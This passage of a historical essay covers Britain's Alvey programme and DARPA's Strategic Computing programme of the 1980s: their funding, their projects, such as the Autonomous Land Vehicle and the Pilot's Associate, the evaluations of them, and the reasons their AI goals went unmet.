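Even the IKBS money was only partly for AI. By June 1987 the government had put about £33 million into IKBS, £17 million of it for new computer designs. The largest project, Flagship, was a £16 million attempt by ICL, Plessey, Imperial College and Manchester University to develop a parallel machine. A 1986 newspaper report, *British plan for fifth generation computer*, described its goal as a computer that could talk in several languages and simulate thought. Logic programming, the central idea of the Japanese plan, received less than £4 million.

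The share of Alvey's spending that went to intelligent machines depends on which projects are counted. In Keliher's figures, intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), excluding the new computer designs, accounted for about 8% of the £202 million of public money. Adding research on speech and images raises the share to 15%. Adding the parallel computers and every large demonstration project brings it to 36%, but this is too high because some of the demonstrations had little to do with AI. Most of the programme was industrial research that Britain might have wanted even without any Japanese plan.

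Much of it also suited the existing business of a few large companies. GEC, Plessey, ICL, British Telecom and Ferranti received about £65 million between them, half of the public money that went to industry. Keliher argues that because the Alvey report set no clear objectives, these firms could steer the research towards their safest customers, the armed forces and the telephone network. The Ministry of Defence contributed £40 million and strongly influenced a chip programme worth more than three times as much. A spokesman for a software house called the policy on specialised chips "the electronics mafia ripping off the public purse". A senior government technologist rejected this in much cruder terms. One software firm told Keliher that it had joined to get on with research it already wanted to do.

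### What the projects achieved

The programme opened on 1 June 1983 in an office with no supplies. Thatcher wanted hardly any staff, so its director, Brian Oakley, and his colleagues quietly brought in about thirty people from government departments and the research council. By the end of 1986 the directorate had approved 198 projects involving 115 companies.

Officers who monitored the industrial projects rated them on technical progress and on the commercial use of their results. Keliher reproduces the ratings from Alvey's annual report for 1986.

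| Area | Projects with good or excellent progress | Projects with good or excellent commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and design tools | 82% | 43% |
| Software engineering | 73% | 39% |
| IKBS | 73% | 26% |
| Man-machine interface | 68% | 22% |

The IKBS projects were rated as having made about as much technical progress as those in software engineering, but fewer had found a use. The programme made these ratings itself, halfway through, so they are better for comparing the areas than for judging the whole programme. Alvey was supposed to pay for "pre-competitive" research, which is far enough from any product that companies can share it, so a high score for commercial use was not always a good sign. Keliher suspected that projects with quick results were often improving things the companies already sold. Systems Designers, for example, won support for two projects to extend POPLOG,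 a programming system from Sussex University that it was already selling around the world.

The large demonstration projects were meant to show what the new technologies could do for users. One, led by ICL, put social security rules into a system that would help staff and claimants work out entitlements. The team demonstrated part of it in 1987. Another had a goal similar to one of Japan's 1981 targets, a typewriter that took dictation. Plessey and three universities planned a word processor that would recognise more than 20,000 spoken words by 1989, twice the Japanese figure. Early tests used 5,000 words, and one of the project's software packages went on sale. But Plessey stopped work in 1987, saying that it could not raise the money from investors, lacked the marketing skills and had no computer powerful enough to run the system. GEC was considering whether to take over the work.

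Georghiou counts a Racal-led project on mobile information systems as a longer-term success, calling it an important step towards the company's Vodafone service. But Alvey announced its first major project in April 1984 and Vodafone opened in 1985, so the research can have contributed little to the launch, though it may have helped with later services.

Collaboration went better, and Keliher considered it the programme's most outstanding success. Only three of the people he interviewed criticised it. Companies and universities worked together on 40 of the 55 projects in the man-machine interface area and 47 of the 103 in IKBS, where universities ran another 49 without a company. Stansell also credits Alvey with bringing leading scientists back to Britain. The programme's electronic mail system was supposed to create a new research community, but only about 600 of nearly 2,000 participants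 registered, and they sent some 40 messages a day. The system was hard to use and could not transfer files properly.

### The evaluations

The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, reviewed the programme's value for money in *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology*. It published the review in March 1988, three months before the planned end of the five-year term. Many projects were still running, so it was too early to tell whether their results would sell.

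Researchers from the universities of Manchester and Sussex had more time. The trade department and the research council commissioned them to evaluate Alvey while it was happening, and they followed it from 1983 to 1990. They could therefore observe projects as they developed instead of relying on what participants remembered years later. Their final report was Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991).

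According to Georghiou, who co-wrote it, the evaluation found that Alvey had largely met its technical objectives. It had strengthened university research in AI and established new skills in British industry. It had also partly met its aim of changing how research was organised, by building a large community of researchers used to working with companies. But the overall conclusion was downbeat. GEC and Plessey were losing ground to foreign competitors, and few firms were able or willing to turn the AI research into products. Academics were especially critical of their industrial partners. The rules could also hinder research, as when one project had to use a British computer that somebody considered far worse than the American alternative.

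Oakley, who directed the programme until 1987, agreed about the results. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he said the programme had improved collaboration, trained skilled people and introduced new techniques to industry, but had not yet led to many commercially successful products. He blamed the conditions for investment in Britain, especially years of high interest rates. Having run the programme, he had an interest in blaming outside conditions, but Plessey's failure to find investors for its word processor gives his explanation some support.

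Georghiou puts more weight on the design of the programme. Ministers disliked anything close to the market, so Alvey paid for research and did little to involve users, train more people or find patient investors. Keliher complains that companies used money meant for long-range research on work close to their existing products. The two criticisms can both be true, because a company could use a grant to improve something it already sold and still have no money or customers for a new invention.

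### What followed Alvey

Lobbying for a successor began before Alvey was half over. In January 1986 a committee under the industrialist Austin Bide started work on a new plan, consulting much more widely than Alvey had. It recommended another research programme and a separate one to help people use the technology. The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* shows how much more ambitious the plans had become.

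By then Baker had moved to another post, and relations between the government and GEC had almost broken down. The directorate had committed all of Alvey's money by February 1987, but ministers had still not answered Bide late that year. According to the encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme*, funding shrank in scale and scope from 1988 and other initiatives took over. Companies and universities continued to run joint projects under ESPRIT, and Georghiou traces the organisation of later European research programmes to it.

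## The United States Strategic Computing programme

Strategic Computing was the largest of the three national programmes, and DARPA paid for it in addition to its ordinary computing research. The fullest account is *Strategic Computing: DARPA and the Quest for Machine Intelligence*, by the historians Roland and Shiman (2002). They interviewed the people who ran the programme and found many of the best documents in the attics and garages of former staff. They concluded that DARPA never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, but some of the technology was remarkably successful.

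### Why DARPA acted

The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In autumn 1981 he told the agency's new director, Robert Cooper, that computer research needed much more money. Kahn thought budgets had been too tight in the 1970s and that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid development. By coincidence, MITI was presenting its plan in Tokyo at about the same time.

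Roland and Shiman describe several causes of the programme, including Kahn's belief that the technology was ripe. President Reagan was rapidly increasing military spending and wanted weapons that the Soviet Union could not quickly match. The Falklands War of 1982 had shown how vulnerable a modern navy was to "smart" missiles. Japan seemed to be challenging the American lead in computers. Roland and Shiman also stress the part Kahn and Cooper played in turning these general concerns into a particular programme.

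The common claim that Japan provoked Strategic Computing is only partly true. Kahn's first written proposal, in September 1982, featured Japan prominently and justified the cost by the need to stay ahead in AI. But Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and decided that its researchers were far behind and had chosen the wrong approach. They kept citing the Japanese threat because it persuaded Congress. Cooper later admitted that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies". By May 1983, Kahn's draft named the Soviet Union as the main rival instead.

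Others were sincerely worried about the Japanese project, including Cooper's superior at the Pentagon and the head of MIT's computer science laboratory. Feigenbaum's testimony had alarmed members of Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the $50 million he wanted for the first year was too little. Reagan signed the law that funded the programme on 8 December 1983. Kahn would probably have asked for the money even without a Japanese project, but he might not have received so much.

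### A plan in layers

DARPA illustrated the military need with a radar used in a recent war. Four enemy aircraft approached together and then split up as they came over the horizon. The radar's computer kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The solution was simple, but troops in the field could not reprogram the radar, and specialists at home took several days to write and deliver new software. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to such surprises on their own.

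Kahn drew the plan as a pyramid. The bottom layer was shared services for researchers, such as networks, computers and a way to get chips made. The layers above it were, in order, better chips, parallel computers that would use them, and four AI functions that would run on those computers: vision, speech recognition, understanding of written language, and expert systems. Three military applications were near the top: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and a system to help navy commanders manage a battle.

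The applications were supposed to "pull" the research along. The vehicle would need vision, the pilot's assistant would need speech recognition, and the naval system would need to answer questions in English. All three would need expert systems. Each of these capabilities would need faster computers, which would need better chips.

Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel doubted that AI was ready for the Strategic Computing programme. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's System/360, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they could not yet solve. Robert Everett, who had helped build America's computerised air defences, thought the armed forces needed to understand their problems better before they bought more computing power. Brooks recommended powerful small computers, which commercial firms were already improving. His advice proved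 sound, since ordinary workstations soon displaced the specialised machines that AI researchers used. But by the time the panel reported in December 1984, DARPA had already awarded many of the contracts.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected to the programme's purpose. Its members warned that a self-driving scout vehicle could soon become a robot tank, and that unreliable software might one day control nuclear weapons. Many suspected a connection with Reagan's missile defence plan, announced in March 1983. Cooper thought that plan would not work and transferred $300 million of DARPA's missile defence research to a separate office.

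### Kahn against Cooper

Kahn and Cooper agreed on the aims of the programme but not on how to reach them. Kahn wanted to pay good university groups to improve the general technology and let applications follow. He compared research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have described the American West before they crossed it. Cooper, an engineer who had directed a NASA space centre, wanted industry to build specific systems by specific dates. Members of Congress had told him privately that a request for hundreds of millions of dollars needed a clear return.

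In 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had the plan rewritten by Lynn Conway, a chip designer who had just joined DARPA from Xerox. Her team cut the number of AI topics from twelve to four and gave the military applications much more prominence. Kahn found the new version "inflammatory". He agreed to provide the dated milestones it still lacked, but only if it named no author. He then asked leading researchers to predict what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money.

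The published plan kept both men's ideas without reconciling them. The applications were meant to use the results of the research, but work on the two had to start at the same time because Congress was paying for applications. Contractors therefore began with equipment they could already buy and hoped to replace it later.

Kahn and Conway fought for control of Strategic Computing through the first half of 1984, and Cooper eventually separated them. All three left DARPA in 1985, Conway in March, Cooper in July and Kahn in September. According to Roland and Shiman, the programme had no office or head of its own from February 1985 until June 1986.

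### What it cost

DARPA planned to spend about $600 million over the programme's first five years, including $50 million in the 1984 financial year, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. The programme received $49 million in 1984, but its 1985 budget was cut to $72 million, and funding tightened again in 1986.

The final figure of $1 billion covers ten years and the $600 million covered five, so the higher figure does not mean that the programme overspent. If DARPA had gone on spending $150 million a year from 1986 to 1993, the total would have been about $1.35 billion.

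In the first year, AI received the smallest share of the funding, at 13%. Chips received 30%, shared services 23%, parallel computers 19% and the military applications 15%. Roland and Shiman explain that projects in the lower layers were already running and could use money immediately, while the AI and application projects still needed planning. DARPA expected the applications' share to grow later.

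### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The self-driving vehicle was the programme's public showpiece. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious, so he "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers protested, and the final schedule was a compromise they still considered too hard.

In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract for the vehicle, worth $10.6 million over three and a half years, to the aerospace company Martin Marietta. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. The vehicle was an eight-wheeled box about ten feet high, with room for racks of computers, and it ran on a test track near Denver.

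For the first demonstration, a video camera sent colour images to a processor that looked for the edges of the road. The vision software used these edges to calculate a series of points along the middle of the road. Another program checked these points against earlier ones and turned them into a path, and a third steered the vehicle along it. The engineers later added a laser scanner that measured the distance to the ground and to obstacles.

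| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a fairly straight paved road for 1 km, using vision at least 75% of the way | 1,016 metres at about 3.5 km/h, with 870 metres under visual control |
| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h on straight road, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, turn round at a junction and come back, using vision throughout | Passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
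| Summer 1987 | Cross open country on a route the vehicle planned from a digital map | Drove around gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes |
| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h on the road and avoid obstacles | Averaged 14 km/h, reached 20 km/h and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h |

The laboratory cart that DARPA had described in its plan needed 15 minutes to move a metre, while Martin Marietta's vehicle needed about one second in its first demonstration. The vehicle could do this with off-the-shelf computers because finding the edges of a road is much easier than understanding a whole scene. But its top speed on a road in 1987 was only a third of the 60 km/h that DARPA wanted across open country.

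The vision software worked differently from one day to the next. Dirt from other vehicles hid the edge of the road, and the software misinterpreted shadows and patches of fresh asphalt. In autumn, when the sun was low, polished pebbles in the road surface glittered and produced false readings.

The Maryland researchers wrote four road-following programs, and none worked everywhere:

- The "vanishing point" program worked in the laboratory, but on a real road it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back underneath itself.
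- The "flat-earth" program was fast, but it worked only on level ground.
- The "hill-and-dale" program could handle slopes but not curves.
- The "zero-bank" program could handle curves as well, but it was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

Faster computers would have solved the main problem with only the last of these four. The other three relied on assumptions about roads that were often wrong. In its 1983 estimates, DARPA had treated vision largely as a question of computing power, and the vehicle's record is good evidence that this was a mistake.

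The frequent demonstrations also made Martin Marietta cautious. Its engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, which left little time to try the experimental software that other researchers were writing. On 6 November 1987, the day after the most successful demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University praised the engineers but called the work "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, which few researchers used. The army had shown little interest, and one officer pointed out that a huge, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

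Carnegie Mellon's researchers had meanwhile built their own test vehicle, Navlab, from a Chevrolet van. At first it ran at 10 centimetres a second, with graduate students on board. The researchers kept working after the larger project ended, and a successor built on an army truck later reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. It used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, an approach the planners of Strategic Computing had largely disregarded. Even so, the group repeated in 1991 that no single vision system could deal with every kind of road.

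### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was to be an electronic crew member for a fighter aircraft. Its five expert systems would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft's equipment, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot, who could give some orders by voice.

The air force wanted the system and did much of the planning itself. Two teams began work in 1986. According to the Good Science Project's history of the programme's applications, DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million for a version for air combat and McDonnell $8.8 million for a version for attacking ground targets. Each company agreed to pay half the development cost because it hoped to win the contract for the next fighter.

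Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The system found a stuck fuel valve and dealt with it, drew up a new plan when the mission changed, advised the pilot how to evade an attack and released flares. But it took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight, a sixth of the speed a pilot would need. The plan had called for expert systems to run at five times real time by 1993, 30 times as fast as Lockheed's system.

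The slow speed did not alarm the developers, who had not used the fastest computers available and expected better ones within a few years. The air force was pleased with the demonstration and hoped to have a flyable version within three years. A second demonstration, in November 1989, showed that the system could also reason from incomplete sensor readings. But the project ended around 1991 without producing a version for real aircraft. The demonstrations showed that several expert systems could work together on a realistic task, but only in a simulator, where the developers controlled what could happen.

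### Naval battle management

One of the navy's two projects continued earlier work by Carnegie Mellon and put a system on an aircraft carrier to watch for threats to the ships around it and recommend responses. The system was also meant to interview the officers who used it and turn their answers into new rules.

The other project served the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. It too had five expert systems. One tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped assign them. The others were to compare American and enemy forces, simulate campaigns, write operational plans and help develop strategy for the whole region. The 1983 plan had estimated that naval battle management would need about 20,000 rules, roughly ten times as many as a typical expert system had at the time.

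The developers set up a test room near the fleet's operations centre and fed it the same information the centre received. Naval officers tried each version on real problems and told the developers what to change. Mistakes did no harm because nothing in the test room could affect actual operations.

Roland and Shiman judge the Pearl Harbor project the most successful of the original applications, because the fleet's staff treated the test system as a working tool. The system had two large advantages over the land vehicle. Its users wanted it and helped design it, and most of its information arrived as messages and records, so it did not have to interpret camera images. Its success is therefore weak evidence that machines could see, plan and act by themselves.

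### Speech and language

Speech recognition came closest to meeting its original targets. DARPA wanted one system that could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker in an office, and another that could recognise 500 words in a place as noisy as a cockpit. The agency had abandoned the field in 1976 after a five-year programme failed to produce a system that kept up with a speaker.

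The new systems relied on statistics. Researchers divided spoken English into 48 basic sounds, plus silence, and used a method called hidden Markov models to estimate from recordings how likely each sound was to produce a given pattern in the signal. They also counted how often particular words followed one another. "Right" and "write" sound the same, for instance, but "right" follows "turn" far more often, so a system could choose the correct word after "turn" without using the meaning of either.

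By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words as fast as people spoke them, with more than 90% accuracy, according to the Good Science Project. This was impressive, but a pilot or commander would have needed higher accuracy, because a system that gets 90% of words right, with independent errors, will get every word of a ten-word order right only about a third of the time.

Roland and Shiman report that speech systems with a vocabulary of 10,000 words were running by the end of the programme. They could understand any speaker against moderate background noise, provided the speaker was not under much stress. Work on written English also beat its targets for vocabulary and errors. Both fields benefited from faster computers and had a clear measure of success, the number of words a system got wrong.

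### Why the general expert system failed

To avoid writing a new expert system for every task, DARPA wanted a "shell", a program that already contained the reasoning machinery and needed only the facts and rules of a particular subject. Researchers had made one in the 1970s by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN. DARPA now wanted a much more powerful shell that would suit almost any military use and support systems of 30,000 rules, applying 12,000 rules a second.

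Two small Californian companies won the contracts in 1984, and Feigenbaum had helped to found or guide both. Teknowledge had mainly done consulting, while IntelliCorp had until recently sold computer services to genetic engineers. IntelliCorp promised a shell that could plan, explain its conclusions, consider several hypothetical situations at once, and withdraw a conclusion when the facts behind it changed. Researchers had built programs with some of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all in one program.

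Neither company succeeded. Teknowledge's shell, ABE, was late and incomplete, although developers used it for prototypes of the Pilot's Associate and one of the Pearl Harbor systems. IntelliCorp added several of the promised features to a product it already sold, but after its chief researcher left in October 1987, his colleagues each worked on their own part and nobody integrated the parts. Both companies largely went back to building systems for individual customers.

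Inexperience and short contracts explain some of this, but the idea of a general-purpose shell also had a more basic weakness. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987, argued that expert systems worked because clever programmers had tailored them to narrow problems, and that the field had not found general principles that a shell could contain. His predecessor, Saul Amarel, had similarly concluded from his own work in AI that the best way to solve a problem depended on what one knew about it. Schwartz told both companies to expect no more money once their contracts ran out. Successful expert systems remained specialised in later years, which supports his view.

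A shell would also have left most of the work undone. According to Roland and Shiman, MYCIN's 475 rules took 20 person-years to produce. At that rate, a system with 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. A good shell would have saved some of this time, but not the time spent getting the rules from experts.

### Chips, parallel machines and a logistics planner

MOSIS, one of the most useful parts of the programme, had little to do with AI. The University of Southern California ran the service, which made experimental chips for researchers who could not afford a production run. It began in January 1981, almost three years before Strategic Computing, which later paid a large part of its costs.

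Conway and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology had made the service possible by simplifying the rules of chip design. A student could draw a chip according to these rules and send the design over the ARPANET. MOSIS combined many people's designs on one silicon wafer, hired a commercial factory to make it, and posted the finished chips back about two months later. A production run cost $50,000 to $60,000, but a researcher could buy a single small chip for $258. Because some chips always had defects, MOSIS made several copies of each. If each copy had a 40% chance of being faulty, three copies gave a 94% chance that at least one would work.

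The MOSIS service handled more than 12,000 projects in the 1980s. They included early versions of the simplified processors that Sun Microsystems and MIPS later sold, and a graphics chip that led to the founding of Silicon Graphics. Some of these designs came before Strategic Computing, so the programme deserves credit for expanding MOSIS but not for all of the service's best results.

DARPA also paid for several kinds of parallel computer at once, since nobody knew which would work best. The most famous was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis had designed at MIT for AI and sold through his company, Thinking Machines. It had up to 65,536 very simple processors. Carnegie Mellon's Warp passed data along a row of more powerful processors and was well suited to images. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency specified a single machine a thousand times as fast as a Cray supercomputer.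 The project fell behind as technology changed, and the agency cancelled it in 1988 before the machine was built.

DARPA's approach showed that parallel computers could solve many practical problems, but selling them was harder. Thinking Machines sold about 125 Connection Machines, mostly to government and research laboratories, and many stood idle because they were hard to program. The company lost $20 million in 1993 and filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994.

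The best-known military success was DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which scheduled the movement of troops and supplies. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes how American forces used it during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991 to plan transport for up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. It produced plans in hours that had previously taken weeks. DARPA said that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI, but DARPA was judging its own work, and the claim depends on how one values the time saved in a war. Still, DART was useful, and it did not require computer vision, speech recognition or general knowledge of the world.

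### The turn to high-performance computing

The programme's goal changed before its money ran out. In 1987 Stephen Squires, who managed the parallel computers, drafted a plan to concentrate on machines for scientific calculation, with the target of a computer that could do a trillion arithmetic operations a second. The original plan was to build computers that could handle symbols and rules, and Cooper had told Congress in 1983 that the armed forces had little use for machines that only did arithmetic.

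The change made practical sense because parallel computers were improving quickly and suited scientists' large calculations, such as simulations, while AI had produced no general system to run on them. Schwartz's doubts about AI and the collapse of the market for specialised AI computers also pushed DARPA in this direction.

Squires's work became part of a wider federal effort in high-performance computing, which Congress put into law in 1991. Its organisers spoke of "grand challenges" in science instead of the machine intelligence described in the 1983 plan. Roland and Shiman call one of their chapters "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing", but many of the same people carried on with similar methods.

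MITI and the British government commissioned assessments of their programmes' results, but DARPA never published one measuring its own results against the 1983 plan. It hired Roland and Shiman in the early 1990s to write a history, but the two sides argued for months over whether the agency could reject the manuscript. A new head of the computing office then decided to cancel the contract because he thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and critics would use an unfavourable one against the agency. Roland finished the book without DARPA's money, and it came out in 2002, nine years after the programme ended.

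## Why the goals were not met

People who worked on the three programmes, and their critics, blamed the disappointments on the effort of turning knowledge into rules, the wrong hardware, too little computing power, poor management, parts that did not fit together, indifferent companies and inflated promises. Comparing the programmes is a rough way to test these explanations. Japan backed logic programming in one central laboratory. The United States spread its money among universities and contractors, whose AI researchers mostly used the language Lisp. British companies largely chose their own research. None of the three programmes produced a machine that could make sense of an unfamiliar scene or reason outside a narrow subject, so a cause found in only one country is unlikely to be the main one. A good explanation must also be consistent with the successes, especially DARPA's work on speech.

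### Rules that people had to write and maintain

XCON, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, was one of the decade's most successful expert systems. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and puts the saving at $25 million a year. Roland and Shiman give the company's own estimate as $40 million.

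However, the rules needed constant work. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed well, but it was getting harder to change. The product range was too complex for one person to keep track of, so Digital divided the rules into modules and let its staff specialise. It also designed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor to XCON in it.

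Rules in an expert system affect one another through the facts they share, so adding one can require changes to others, although in theory each can be added separately. Suppose one rule puts a disk controller in the first free slot of a cabinet, and Digital then starts selling a memory board that works only in that slot. The rule for the new board may be correct and still fail because the older rule has already filled the slot. Someone has to find the conflict and decide which rule goes first. XCON also did not learn from the orders it processed, so when it made a mistake, a person had to notice, find the rule responsible and correct it.

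XCON's subject was unusually convenient because Digital had designed the parts and kept a catalogue of them. Law is a harder subject because parliaments and courts change it at unpredictable intervals. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) wrote that this problem had limited the practical use of legal expert systems. ICOT's program for criminal cases and the Alvey programme's social security system both depended on rules that could change in this way.

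Hand-written rules were also brittle, failing abruptly on cases their writers had not foreseen. A rule of thumb usually records what an expert does but not why, so the program cannot work out what to do when its rules fail. A program could instead reason from the underlying principles, but Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, judged that such programs were usually too slow for large practical problems, because each step of reasoning achieved so little. This is the best argument for ICOT's machines, which carried out small steps of reasoning very quickly. But a longer chain of reasoning also has more possible wrong turns, and the number of possible paths can grow much faster than the speed of any machine.

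Expectations fell as researchers gained experience. DARPA had wanted expert systems of 30,000 rules. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led Teknowledge's work on a general expert system, put the goal at 10,000 rules or more. When he revised the article in 1992, he gave no figures for speed and wrote that the field lacked a theory of how to organise knowledge so that large systems remained intelligible.

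Much of what went wrong in Japan and the United States came from the effort needed to write knowledge by hand. ICOT gave up its work on speech and pictures because it could not supply the background knowledge this work needed, and DARPA's general expert system would have left users to write the rules themselves. There is less evidence from Britain because the Alvey programme set few technical targets that it could clearly miss.

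### Special-purpose and ordinary computers

Around 1980, building computers specially for AI made sense. Lisp and Prolog programs ran slowly on ordinary machines, and university researchers had to share large computers with many other users. A Lisp machine gave one researcher a fast computer designed for Lisp.

DARPA's purchases show how briefly this advantage lasted. In March 1984 the agency approved buying 30 machines from the leading maker, Symbolics, for $2,759,325, or about $92,000 each. A later batch of a smaller model cost $54,600 per machine. By early 1986, according to Roland and Shiman, Lisp machines still cost three to four times as much as new general-purpose workstations, even with DARPA's discounts. The workstations could run Lisp programs and do other work. DARPA bought 23 of them from Sun Microsystems in February 1986 and had 45 on order by June. One Lisp machine company,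 LMI, went out of business in 1987, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

Ronald Ohlander, who ran the purchases, said that DARPA had simply bought what researchers asked for. Roland and Shiman reply that AI researchers were out of touch with developments in hardware and that DARPA followed them "blindly down a dead end". Still, the mistake was fairly cheap, since DARPA had spent a little over $8 million on Lisp machines by the end of 1985 and researchers got several years of use out of them.

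ICOT's processors seem to have kept pace with improvements in ordinary microprocessors, although this story suggests that they fell behind. Ueda puts the Multi-PSI, completed in 1988, at 5 million LIPS, or about 78,000 for each of its 64 processors. He puts PIM/m, which ran the same language in 1992, at 200 million LIPS, or about 780,000 for each of its 256 processors. That is a tenfold increase per processor in four years, or nearly eightfold using the lower speed that MITI's committee reported. Ordinary microprocessors were improving by about 50% a year, or about fivefold over four years. These are peak speeds, and the comparison is rough.

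ICOT built too few machines to spread the cost of a new design as widely as workstation makers could. It made about 400 of its single-user machines and only six Multi-PSIs, while workstation makers could count on many thousands of sales. The follow-on project spent ¥2.8 billion in 1993 and 1994 and produced, among other results, KLIC, the translator that let ICOT's programs run on ordinary computers. When Ueda revived KLIC in 2016, a single processor core costing about ¥10,000 ran programs ten times as fast as ten cores had twenty years earlier.

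Competition from ordinary computers therefore explains why Lisp machine companies failed and why almost nobody outside ICOT used its machines, but not why the programmes missed their AI goals. Cheap, fast computers should have made those goals easier to reach, whoever built them. ICOT's programs still lacked the knowledge they needed after KLIC removed the need for ICOT's hardware.

### Computing power and the desert race

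DARPA wanted computers that could run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second for vision. If too little computing power was the main obstacle, self-driving vehicles should have succeeded soon after that speed became affordable.

A single desktop processor reached about 10 billion instructions a second on standard tests around 2003, and the best desktop chips passed 100 billion around 2010. On 8 October 2005 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. Five of the 23 starters completed the 212 km course. The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen that Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford University had fitted with lasers, a camera and six computers. It finished in just under seven hours.

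| | DARPA's goal in 1983 | Stanley in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Up to 50 km | 212 km |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | About 61 km/h |
| Instructions a second | 10 to 100 billion, for vision alone | Very roughly 10 billion, for everything |
| Choice of route | By the vehicle | By the organisers, who supplied nearly 3,000 points along the course |

The figure for Stanley's computers, which assumes about one instruction per tick of their 1.6 GHz clocks, is close to the lower end of DARPA's estimate. But Stanley's task was easier in one important way, and it also had satellite navigation, which was not fully available until the 1990s. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the planners had the right idea and only lacked the machines.

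The previous race, in March 2004, is better evidence. Fifteen vehicles set off across the same desert, and the best of them covered less than 12 km. Computers did not improve nearly enough in the next nineteen months to explain the difference, but the teams had more time to test their vehicles and write better software. By then, adequate computing power was necessary but not sufficient.

The methods had also changed since the 1980s. DARPA's first vehicle looked for the edges of the road, using assumptions people had written about what a road looked like. Stanley used lasers to find a patch of ground just ahead that was smooth enough to drive on. Its software learned the colours of that patch and looked for similar ground in the camera image, beyond the lasers' range. It kept relearning as the light and the surface changed. The team also used recordings of a person driving to set the rules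 for telling obstacles from safe ground. This tuning was part of a new statistical method that cut the share of safe ground mistaken for obstacles from about an eighth to far below 1%.

Carnegie Mellon's experience suggests that DARPA had overestimated how much computing power was needed just to follow a road. In the 1990s the university's researchers ran one of their Navlab vehicles, a Honda Accord, from a notebook computer unrelated to Strategic Computing. An earlier Navlab program, a small neural network, learned to steer from a human driver's example, using camera images reduced to 30 by 32 pixels.

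*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, argues that AI in the 1980s had too little computing power and no methods that could have used more. The vehicles support both claims. Expert systems support the second, because processors became thousands of times faster without making the systems' rules more general.

### Management and missing parts

Japan and the United States made opposite management mistakes, if their critics are right. ICOT settled on logic programming before it opened and kept to it for eleven years, while DARPA kept changing course. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing. In 1985, for example, Ohlander proposed that one contractor in each field of AI assemble the others' work into a complete system. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office that autumn, had little faith in this plan. His successor,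 Jack Schwartz, preferred to fund whatever was already making progress.

ICOT's rigid plan and DARPA's constantly changing one had similar results in AI, so neither is likely to be the main reason the goals were not met. But ICOT's plan made it hard to switch to methods that learned from data, and DARPA's changes meant that its contractors couldn't count on support for work that took longer than one manager's term.

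Roland and Shiman prefer another explanation, that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", meaning that its parts were never integrated. The vehicle's history is good evidence for this. DARPA signed many of the research contracts after those for the applications. MIT, for instance, got its contract for vision research in August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first demonstration. Martin Marietta's computers did not run Unix, the operating system most academics used, and for years the company had no connection to the ARPANET, so researchers could not easily send it their programs.

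Even parts that worked separately caused problems when combined. In early 1986 the engineers mounted the camera on a device that turned it to follow curves in the road. The vehicle then swerved from side to side until it ran off the road. The engineers soon fixed the software, but then the heavy camera stripped the device's gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly. Carnegie Mellon, which was supposed to combine the work of eleven other vision contractors, eventually decided it was easier to write what it needed itself.

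In both countries, some of the necessary parts did not exist, so better coordination would have saved time but could not have supplied what was missing. ICOT made its parts fit together and still had no system that could translate or understand pictures. No contractor could have connected the American vehicle to a general vision program, because nobody had written one.

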